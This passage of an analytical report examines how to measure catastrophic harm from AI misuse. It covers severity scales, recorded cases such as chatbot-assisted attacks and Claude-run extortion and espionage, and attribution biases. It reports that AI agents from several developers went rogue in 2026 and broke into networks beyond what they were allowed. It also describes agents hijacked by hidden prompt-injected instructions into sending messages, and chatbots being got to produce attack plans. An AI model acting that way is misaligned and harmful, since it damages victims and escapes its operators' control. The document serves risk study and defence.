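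Their framework converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and this pair gets a 7. A level 3 event with at least a 1 in 10 chance also gets a 7, and its expected deaths could be as low as 70. The final report gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. This keeps the worst danger visible, but a group with fifty separate dangers at level 7 gets the same rating as a group with one.

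### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Analysts can count deaths, dollars and lost jobs, but it's much harder to measure the harm from an AI-assisted propaganda campaign that makes voters stop trusting elections, or from surveillance that makes people afraid to speak. Wisakanto and colleagues describe this kind of damage in words, such as "martial law" at level 3. They also put Brexit and the Iraq War at the same level, which is a political judgement that many people would reject.

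*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rubric, adapted from two earlier frameworks, with five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. The table below gives five of these kinds in shortened form and omits discrimination, harmful content, infrastructure damage, property damage and environmental damage.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Rights | Privacy |
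|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Minor inconvenience at most | Small leak of basic data at most |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Severe restrictions on thousands of people | Data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Widespread violations against thousands | Data on up to 1 million people |
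| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Near-total loss of rights for up to millions | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Human-rights catastrophe across continents | Total surveillance state |

Few people would dispute the order within a column. An authoritarian takeover is plainly worse than voter suppression, which is worse than a few irregularities at the polls. The rows, which equate different kinds of harm, are much harder to defend. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as a $10,000 loss. An authoritarian takeover is rated "severe", the same as a $100 million loss or a leak of two million people's data. Saeri and colleagues accept that harms in the same row may not be equivalent,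 and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. They think settling such comparisons would need a separate study.

The rubric also has no baseline. Governments suppressed votes and spied on their citizens long before AI, so an assessor has to decide how much of the damage to attribute to AI. One expert in the study asked whether the levels meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. An analyst can at least try to subtract one sum of money from another, but can't subtract "systematic voter suppression" from "authoritarian takeover", so an ordinal scale can express uplift only as a move from one level to another.

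### What the 272 experts said

Saeri and colleagues used the rubric in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

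On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions. They put the category closest to deliberate mass harm, which combines weapons and cyberattacks, at 21% (95% confidence interval: 15% to 28%). With "pragmatic" precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

The study also reports a mean severity for each risk, but these means have the problem with averages described earlier. Weapons and cyberattacks have a mean of 3.49 out of 5, and so does the risk of developers racing one another, but the experts gave racing only a 16.6% chance of catastrophe.

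### A million deaths or $100 billion

In a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the finding doesn't mean that each risk has a more than 10% chance of killing a million people. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic. At the US government's rate for valuing deaths, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the financial threshold.

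The mismatch was even larger in an early version, which set the financial threshold at $10 billion, or $10,000 for each of the million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already caused more damage than that. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss now fits no level. The start of the "severe" level pairs 100 deaths with $100 million, or $1 million per death. At that rate, the catastrophic financial threshold would be $1 trillion.

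The threshold is even easier to reach because the question covered all the harm from a risk over five years, whether or not it came from a single incident. Spread evenly, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of the world's output. In 2024, Americans alone reported internet-crime losses to the FBI equal to most of that yearly amount.

Some of the experts' comments use this reasoning. Comments on cyberattacks and on fraud put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year and say AI-related losses have already passed it. Another expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the harm would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. The comments are anonymous, so it's unclear how many experts reasoned this way. It can't have been all of them, or weapons and cyberattacks would have scored close to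 100%.

The averages probably mix answers to different questions. If ten experts out of a hundred are certain that damage will pass the $100 billion mark, and the other ninety are thinking of mass death and give it a 2% chance, the average is 11.8%, which matches neither group's estimate. Asking about deaths and dollars separately, and about single events separately from five-year totals, would have avoided this.

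Another reason for caution is that the experts specialise in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, so they don't directly contradict the study. The study's 18 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of the risks. The finding is weak evidence about the chance of a million deaths, though it gives decent support to the claim that people who study AI risk expect serious harm.

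### Damage that lasts

The Delphi rubric grades infrastructure damage almost entirely by area, from a local outage to several countries without power. It rates a nationwide internet blackout "severe" however long it lasts. Duration matters because a month-long power cut can kill people, while an hour-long one is an inconvenience. The rubric's environmental column takes more account of how lasting the damage is, with levels that run from reversible damage to the extinction of species. Wisakanto and colleagues account for duration in their count of lost jobs by including only people out of work for a year or more.

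*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats the duration of harm separately from its severity. It defines severity as how many people an event affects and how badly. Duration is captured by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. The playbook covers AI systems that escape human control, but the method could work equally well for misuse.

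Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility. The deaths from a bomb are irreversible, but the explosion is over in a second and leaves nothing to interrupt. Malware might keep spreading for months even though its victims could restore every file from backups.

To place scenarios on the two axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough for an estimate of economic cost. They converted each cost to a score:

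score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. This figure, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, marks the point on the scale at which an event becomes a national one. The Delphi study's $100 billion scores 75, and a million deaths, valued at $14.2 trillion, score 89. Because the scale is logarithmic, the million deaths score only about 15 points more than the Delphi figure, although their cost is more than 100 times as large. The scale's maximum, $550 trillion for human extinction, is only about $69,000 per person.

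The method uses the same cost estimate on both axes for each scenario, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the shortcut and defend it by pointing out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. That's true, but it means total cost already includes duration. An attack that costs $24 billion in one day is plotted at the same point as one that costs $1 billion a month for two years, although a government could still prevent most of the damage from the slow attack. Measuring persistence in days until containment would distinguish the two attacks.

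Financial cost is an especially poor measure of damage to institutions. An economy can grow under a dictatorship, so a coup might score low on financial cost while taking away the rights of everyone in the country. Duration also matters more for institutional damage than for almost any other kind of harm. A country may recover fully if a court overturns a rigged election within a month, but a government that can no longer be voted out may stay in power for decades.

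### Grading the attack itself

One scale for cyberattacks grades the losses, and another grades what the attacker's software did. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit founded by the insurance industry, grades losses by putting major cyber events into one of five categories according to their cost to the British economy and how many organisations they affect.

In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre rated the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as category 3. It estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost £1.9 billion, mostly from lost production. Earlier that year it had rated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single category 2 event, costing between £270 million and £440 million. It grouped them partly because of their timing and similar methods, which is one practical way to decide what counts as one incident.

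A severity level means little without its scale, because the same attack can rank differently on each one. The Jaguar Land Rover attack, which cost roughly $2.5 billion, is in the third of the Centre's five categories, the second of Wisakanto and colleagues' six levels ("tragic") and the fourth of the Delphi study's five ("severe"). It might not reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold, because lost production is probably not property damage.

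Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades actions instead. The scale is for AI agents that can send emails, edit files and so on, and that an attacker has hijacked by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. An agent's grade is that of the worst thing it did:

- L0: nothing harmful;
- L1: a harmful attempt that a safeguard blocked;
- L2: a reversible action that affected only the user;
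- L3: an irreversible action that affected only the user;
- L4: an action that reached someone else or a shared resource;
- L5: an action that gave someone new access or powers;
- L6: a chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last.

The grade does not depend on the size of the loss. If a hijacked agent deletes the only copy of a scientist's ten years of data, the grade is L3, but if it gives an outsider access to a lunch menu, the grade is L5. This method is faster than the Cyber Monitoring Centre's, which has to wait for an attack and then estimate what it cost, because a developer can grade an agent's actions from a test log before anyone has suffered a loss.

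Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on 410 runs in a simulated office. The usual measure in such tests is the share of attacks that succeed. For GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, removing risky tools such as email cut that share from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 protected runs, the agent sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event, an L4 action that the usual measure missed. A different defence, which marks untrusted text, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, while runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three models never took a harmful action.

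Three more advanced language models also graded a sample of the runs from a plain description, and their grades closely matched those from fixed rules. But all three gave every L6 chain an L4 because they graded the worst single step and not the escalation. This is a serious gap for measuring misuse, since large attacks usually take many steps. Turning the grades into expected harm would also require data on how much real victims lose after an L4 or L5 action, which a simulated office can't provide.

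## What recorded cases of AI-enabled misuse show

People have used AI systems while planning shootings, researching bombs, extorting organisations and stealing money. The recorded harm is far below the threshold in most definitions of catastrophe, and it is usually unclear how much of it AI caused.

### Violent attacks

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the widest count of violent cases in its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). By 1 July 2026 it had documented more than 30 public cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) repeated these rounded figures in November.

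Tech Against Terrorism counts a case of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence if AI served as an "operational assistant" in it. That could cover anything from a few questions about bomb-making to months of planning. "Linked to" also doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has a smaller total. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count covers only terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America, so it excludes a bombing in India and probably a school shooting with no extremist motive. But it includes plots that police stopped before anyone was hurt. The two counts are compatible, but neither measures how many attacks AI made possible.

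The table below gives six of the better-known cases. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes those in Las Vegas, Finland and New York, and *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the one at Florida State University. The claim about AI in the Red Fort bombing in Delhi comes from Tech Against Terrorism, as reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The official death toll for that bombing comes from *India's fight against terror* (Deccan Herald).

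| Case | Deaths | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, vehicle explosion, January 2025 | Only the attacker | Planning |
| Florida State University, shooting, April 2025 | 2 | Tactical advice just before the attack, according to chat logs |
| Pirkkala, Finland, school stabbing, May 2025 | None | Drafting a manifesto and preparing |
| New York subway, explosive device, June 2025 | None | Help in making the device, by the suspect's own account |
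| Red Fort, Delhi, bombing, November 2025 | At least 13, including the bomber | Research on bomb-making |
| Tumbler Ridge, shooting, February 2026 | 8, plus the attacker | Months of chats about violence |

Even if Tech Against Terrorism's count includes all six cases, they account for only about 25 of its 70-odd deaths, so most of the deaths come from cases that have had much less public scrutiny.

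An 18-year-old attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed two family members and then five students and a teacher at a local school, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". A complaint described by Michigan Public (2026) alleges that safety staff urged managers to notify the authorities, and that managers shut the account instead. The attacker then opened a second account.

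Court documents released in December 2026 directly quote a Canadian school shooter's chats with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that an amended lawsuit alleges ChatGPT generated elaborate shooting scenarios and helped with 3D-printing a gun part.

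Organised armed groups also use AI. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses it in combat and daily operations, according to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which draws on former members' accounts. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* retells one of these accounts, in which a faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, so AI use doesn't always help the attacker.

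### Cybercrime and fraud

Most details about how criminals use AI in cybercrime come from technology companies' threat reports, because an AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Claude looked for weak points, collected passwords, helped break into networks, chose which data to take and drafted the ransom demands.

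In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

In February 2026, Amazon reported another case, in which a Russian-speaking intruder or small group used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls. The intruder relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a network was well defended. This suggests that AI made simple attacks possible at a larger scale without making the intruder especially skilled.

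Fraud cases more often include a loss figure. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The AI Incident Database's *unknown generative ai developers* listing includes a case in which scammers used ChatGPT and similar tools to pose as students at California community colleges and collect financial aid. The scheme allegedly caused more than $13 million in losses in a year.

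| Case | Victims | AI's share of the work | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | 17 organisations | Most stages, no percentage given | No total; some demands exceeded $500,000 |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 targets, a small number breached | 80% to 90% | No figure |
| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | No figure | No figure |
| Arup, 2024 | 1 company | Faked the other people on the call | About $25 million |
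| California colleges | Many colleges | Helped answer identity checks | Over $13 million in a year |

It is hard to set even upper and lower limits on the losses in the first three rows. If all 17 extortion victims had paid $500,000 each, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. But many extortion victims pay nothing, and restoring systems and notifying patients can cost more than the ransom.

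The 80% to 90% figure is AI's share of the labour, which is a poor guide to its share of the harm. If people do only a tenth of the work they did before, the same team could in principle attack ten times as many targets. But if the team was already short of worthwhile targets, or of ways to use the stolen data, the number of successful attacks might hardly change.

### Did AI cause the harm?

Accounts of these cases often conflate three claims: that the attacker used AI, that AI made the attack easier, and that the harm would not have occurred without AI. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

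There isn't much doubt that the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge case used ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database's *large language model developers* listing, OpenAI has said that the suspect described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT made the attack easier. The lawsuit's account, if accurate, is evidence of practical help, and months of conversation may also have strengthened the attacker's intent. But the plaintiffs have an interest in emphasizing ChatGPT's role, and OpenAI has an interest in downplaying it. It would also help to know whether the attacker acted on the advice, for instance by using the printed part in the shooting.

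It is much harder to show that the victims would be alive if ChatGPT had not existed. People planned school shootings long before there were chatbots. Much of the litigation is instead about whether the police could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had alerted them. If they could have, OpenAI's decision not to alert them was terrible, but the deaths still wouldn't count as uplift, because without ChatGPT there would have been no flagged account to report. AI companies could therefore prevent some attacks by reporting what they see.

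In the extortion case, the evidence that Claude was used comes from Anthropic's logs. Outsiders largely can't verify this because the company didn't name the victims. The evidence that AI made the attack easier is stronger than in the Tumbler Ridge case, because Claude carried out much of the attack instead of only giving advice. Anthropic says this let one person have the impact of a criminal team.

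How much of the extortion would have happened anyway depends on what the criminal could have done without Claude. If the criminal could have broken into only three organisations without it, AI accounts for 14 of the 17 break-ins, but it may account for none if the criminal would have hired skilled partners instead. Other gangs might also have attacked some of the same organisations, in which case AI increased total harm by less than it increased the harm this criminal did.

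The $13 million estimate for the California fraud also covers all the losses, and the share that AI added is unknown. The surge in fake applications began in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so at least some of the fraud had a cause other than chatbots.

Wells concluded in September 2025 that no public case of terrorism appeared to show AI providing capabilities that would have been difficult to get by other means. That conclusion predates the Red Fort and Tumbler Ridge attacks, but it probably still holds for most of the record. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes experts who note that instructions for bombs and printed guns are fairly easy to find online without AI. But AI could make an attack easier without supplying any hard-to-find facts, because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, whereas a novice using a search engine has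 to find, understand and combine the relevant pages.

Analysts can handle the uncertainty by assigning probabilities to what would have happened without AI. Suppose the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have had a 75% chance of killing eight people without ChatGPT and a 25% chance of killing nobody. The expected uplift is then two deaths. If AI accounts for 5% of the 70 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's count, the expected uplift is 3.5 deaths. At 50%, it is 35. The count alone is not enough to choose between these percentages.

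### Biases in the record

Cases usually become public because a company, a court or a journalist reveals them. OpenAI contacted Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker only after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). If the attacker had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, no company would have had the chats.

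Companies differ in how hard they look for misuse and how much they publish. Claude appears often in accounts of AI-assisted hacking partly because Anthropic publishes detailed reports. A company that never looked for misuse would seem to have a cleaner record. ChatGPT is involved in most of the lawsuits over physical harm reviewed in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), but it is the most widely used chatbot. Comparing products would require dividing the number of cases by the number of users and adjusting for how closely each company monitors its users.

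Press attention introduces another bias. The AI Incident Database links 45 reports to its Tumbler Ridge entry and only four to the California fraud. A count based on press coverage will tend to miss thefts that are too small or dull to report. The OECD, which runs its own AI incident monitor, finds that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. A rise in reported incidents may therefore partly reflect a rise in news about AI generally.

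How databases classify cases also affects the totals. The AI Incident Database files Tumbler Ridge under OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police, so an analyst who searched only for attackers' use of AI could miss it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) is a single entry covering several groups linked to ISIS and Al-Qaeda. According to its AI-generated summary, chatbots directly facilitated terrorism and led to deaths. An analyst who copied that summary into a dataset would record a general claim about several groups as one incident in which AI caused deaths.

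Records of misuse can also contain mistakes. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* mentions PromptLock, which the security company ESET had identified as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University and had no victims.

Undetected AI use probably matters more for cybercrime than for shootings. After a shooting, police can usually identify the attacker and search their devices. Hackers often remain anonymous, and a victim who receives a convincing email seldom knows whether a person or a model wrote it. Spies also try to stay hidden, so the known cases may overrepresent careless spies.

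Growth in ordinary AI use, by contrast, raises the count. Suppose 100 people a year plan attacks, and they use chatbots about as often as everyone else. If use in the population rises from 10% to 50%, the number of attackers who used AI rises from 10 to 50, even if AI hasn't caused or improved any of the attacks. Wells expects cases to become more frequent in this way because many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. The total number and severity of attacks would be more informative, although they also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

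These biases won't necessarily cancel out. If Tech Against Terrorism's count of 70 deaths includes half of all relevant deaths, and AI accounts for 10% of the total, the uplift is 70 ÷ 0.5 × 0.1 = 14 deaths. If the count includes only a tenth of the deaths and AI accounts for half of the total, the uplift is 70 ÷ 0.1 × 0.5 = 350 deaths. Both sets of assumptions are made up, but neither is obviously absurd, and their results differ by a factor of 25.

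Evidence of misuse also becomes public slowly. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the chats entered the public record two and a half years later. By the time the evidence about a model's misuse is reasonably complete, attackers have access to much better models.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Because of these gaps, researchers combine recorded cases with tests. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides this work into three stages, each with a question about an AI system X and a malicious use Y.

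The plausibility stage tests whether a system can do a given harmful task at all. Testers act as attackers and try to make the system do it even once. A success is fairly conclusive, but a failure isn't, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might have changed the result. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin that counts a system as plausibly capable if it comes close.

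The performance stage covers how well an AI system does a harmful task, including how reliable and cheap it is and whether it beats what attackers already have. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it couldn't measure uplift because it didn't compare the chatbots with a search engine. Ethics also limits performance tests, since researchers can't give a real propaganda unit a new model to see how much damage the unit does with it.

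In the final stage, observed use, investigators check whether people actually use X for Y. They look for the application, the actor and the frequency. They might expect terrorists to ask for help with a new chemical weapon, for example, but find that terrorists use a model to choose a time and place for an ordinary attack. Goldstein and Sastry recall a similar surprise. In the 1980s, US analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

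Observed cases can show whether attackers used AI, and performance tests can provide evidence on whether AI made their attacks easier. Neither can show on its own that a particular death would not have occurred without AI, because that depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done.

The framework also helps explain why a lack of recorded misuse isn't reassuring about a new system. A model released last week has no history of misuse, so any judgement about it has to come from tests and from what people did with older models. If a model has been available for two years, a lack of known cases is somewhat better evidence that attackers don't find it useful, provided someone was in a position to notice misuse.

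### How far the record is from catastrophe

The deadliest single attack that investigators have publicly linked to an AI chatbot appears to be the Red Fort bombing, which killed at least 13 people. The largest well-documented loss from a single AI-assisted fraud is probably Arup's, at $25 million. The table below divides the main catastrophe thresholds by these two figures. It counts all of the harm as caused by AI, which almost certainly overstates AI's role.

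| Definition | Deaths required | Multiple of Red Fort | Money required | Multiple of Arup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE as amended, Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50, including serious injuries | 4 | More than $1 billion | 40 |
| UK National Risk Register, top category | More than 1,000 | 77 | About $13 billion | 520 |
| OpenAI, 2025; Anthropic, 2023 | About 2,000 | 150 | About $200 billion | 8,000 |
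| Bostrom and Ćirković, lower level | 10,000 | 770 | $10 billion | 400 |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | 77,000 | $100 billion | 4,000 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper level | 10 million | 770,000 | $10 trillion | 400,000 |
| Anthropic, 2026, upper chemical and biological tier | Far beyond COVID-19's 14.9 million | More than 1 million | No figure | None |

Google DeepMind's "severe scale" has no numerical value, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio. The bombing and the Arup fraud are both in the lowest level of Wisakanto and colleagues' six-level scale.

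The recorded cases are closer to the state laws' threshold than the table suggests, because the laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. The Red Fort bomb injured nearly 30 people. If every injury was serious, the total would be about 43, eight short of the threshold. On the same assumption, the total for Tumbler Ridge, where Harrison Dupré reports 27 injured, would be 35. More victims would not bring either attack under SB 53, because neither involved conduct on the law's list. Tech Against Terrorism's total of more than 70 deaths is above 50, but it combines more than 30 cases, and the law applies its threshold to each incident separately.

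A deadlier case may have gone unnoticed. If the cases in this group killed fewer than 80 people in total, and the group includes both Red Fort and Tumbler Ridge, no other case in it can have killed more than about 58. A case with 58 deaths would exceed California's threshold but reach only about a seventeenth of the UK register's. The most likely exception is an attack by Boko Haram, which has killed hundreds of people in single raids and might have used AI in one that nobody has counted.

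## Whether small attacks predict catastrophic ones

No recorded case of AI-enabled misuse has come close to killing thousands of people, yet many researchers regard the record as a warning. They reason that whatever helps people commit small crimes with AI today could help them commit enormous ones later. The argument has five premises:

1. Misuse of AI is growing.
2. AI systems are becoming more capable.
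3. Large attacks differ from small ones mainly in being harder to carry out.
4. AI removes much of that difficulty.
5. Some people would attempt a catastrophic attack if they could.

If all five are true, a catastrophic attack becomes more likely as AI improves, whether or not one has happened yet. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction, and fears that AI will lower the barriers to building them faster than anyone can build safeguards.

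### How well the premises hold up

The growth of misuse is the easiest premise to document, but it matters least because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If an AI system made dangerous pathogens easy to produce next year, the threat would be the same whether chatbot-assisted stabbings had been rising or falling. Case counts also go up whenever more people use chatbots, even if AI has caused no extra attacks. The small cases do show that violent groups are willing to use AI. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that they began using it years ago.

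It's unclear whether AI systems' improving test scores mean more dangerous attackers. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a score measures only part of the risk, which also depends on whether attackers find the tool worth adopting and can do serious damage with it. They tested the leading models of the time as hackers' assistants, found that the models complied with requests but were only moderately accurate, and rated the risk of this use as moderate.

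Their general point still holds, but newer systems have surpassed the test result. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government networks. Those breaches were misalignment rather than misuse, but an agent that can break into a network unasked can presumably also do it for a criminal. The breaches also resolve a doubt raised in 2025 by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, who told Transformer he thought early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself had gone poorly.

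The premise that large attacks are mainly harder versions of small ones is weaker, because many attackers don't want a catastrophe. An extortionist wants a ransom and as little police attention as possible, and a school shooter's targets are usually in one building. Even terrorists who want mass casualties tend to choose simple tools. An article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many anticipated AI threats are still hypothetical.

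The usual reply is that the argument depends only on the few attackers who do want mass deaths. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. For a group like that, difficulty does seem to have been the main obstacle to a much larger attack.

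Whether AI removes the obstacle depends on which part of the attack is difficult. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe a biological attack as a chain from intention and idea to live pathogen, testing and release. A chatbot's information helps mostly near the start. The later stages need materials, equipment and laboratory experience, and some estimates they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. They also found that specialised biology models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, were unreliable outside simulations. They concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk.

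Part of this evidence is out of date. The reviewed trials mostly used models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and none showed a statistically significant advantage over an internet connection. 80,000 Hours cites a newer study in which several AI systems outscored human virologists on a test that emphasises practical know-how, which weakens the claim that chatbots offer only what a library does. The argument about the chain holds up better, because a high score on a written test doesn't give anyone a laboratory. Juelich reports a finding from November 2026 that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, but here too an attacker with a plan still has to carry it out.

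Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, is a good example of AI removing a difficulty that didn't matter much. Language models write convincing emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A second count, by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply, which the group attributes to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. The supply of free domains apparently limited phishing more than the difficulty of writing convincing emails did.

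Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Attackers also now use AI for much more than writing phishing emails. Claude carried out most of the work in the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic described in 2025, so the phishing figures are a poor guide to current systems. Cyberattacks now fit the extrapolation argument better than biological attacks do, because nearly every stage of a cyberattack is done on a computer.

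The number of attempts depends partly on how many people are capable of making one. If one capable person in a million tried to cause an epidemic each year, 30,000 capable people would make 0.03 attempts a year, or one every 33 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, there would be three attempts a year. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure the real one. But the example shows why so much of the concern is about novices, who vastly outnumber experts.

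Limited access to capable AI could keep the number of catastrophic attacks down. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and powerful governments are more likely than terrorists or rogue states to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. But it says terrorists might steal such a model, get around its safeguards or use an open-weight one.

### A curve fitted to forty years of terrorism

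Past attacks offer a way to put numbers on the relationship between small attacks and large ones. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. About 7.5% of them killed at least ten people. Above that size, attacks become rarer in a regular way, which a formula called a power law describes well:

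P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^−(α−1)

Here X is the number of deaths in an attack, m is the smallest death toll included in the fit, and α is estimated from the data. The higher α is, the rarer large attacks are. Clauset and Woodard used an m of 10 and estimated α at 2.4, give or take 0.1.

The calculation for an attack the size of September 11 uses the 2,749 deaths reported in New York. The formula gives (2,749/10)^−1.4 = 0.000385, so about 1 in 2,600 attacks that kill at least ten people would be at least that deadly. The database contains 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the expected number at least as large as September 11 is 994 × 0.000385 = 0.383. The probability of at least one is then 1 − e^−0.383, or about 32%.

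They took more care over uncertainty in their main estimates. They first removed September 11 from the data, so that it couldn't influence the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other types of curve, on which very large attacks are rarer. The estimated probability of an attack as large as September 11 ranged from 11% to 35%, which makes it unlikely, but not extremely so.

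Attacks from before 1998 gave a similar result, so someone with this method and a good database could have warned in 1998 that an attack several times deadlier than any in the data was a realistic possibility. This is probably the best evidence that small attacks can predict large ones.

The catastrophes that worry AI researchers are much larger, and the formula is less reliable that far beyond the data. An attack that kills 100,000 people is 10,000 times as large as the smallest attack used to fit the formula. If α is 2.4, the share of attacks that reach that size is 10,000^−1.4, or about 2.5 in a million. If α is 2.0, the share is 10,000^−1, or 100 in a million. The table below gives the number of attacks of each size per million attacks that kill at least ten people.

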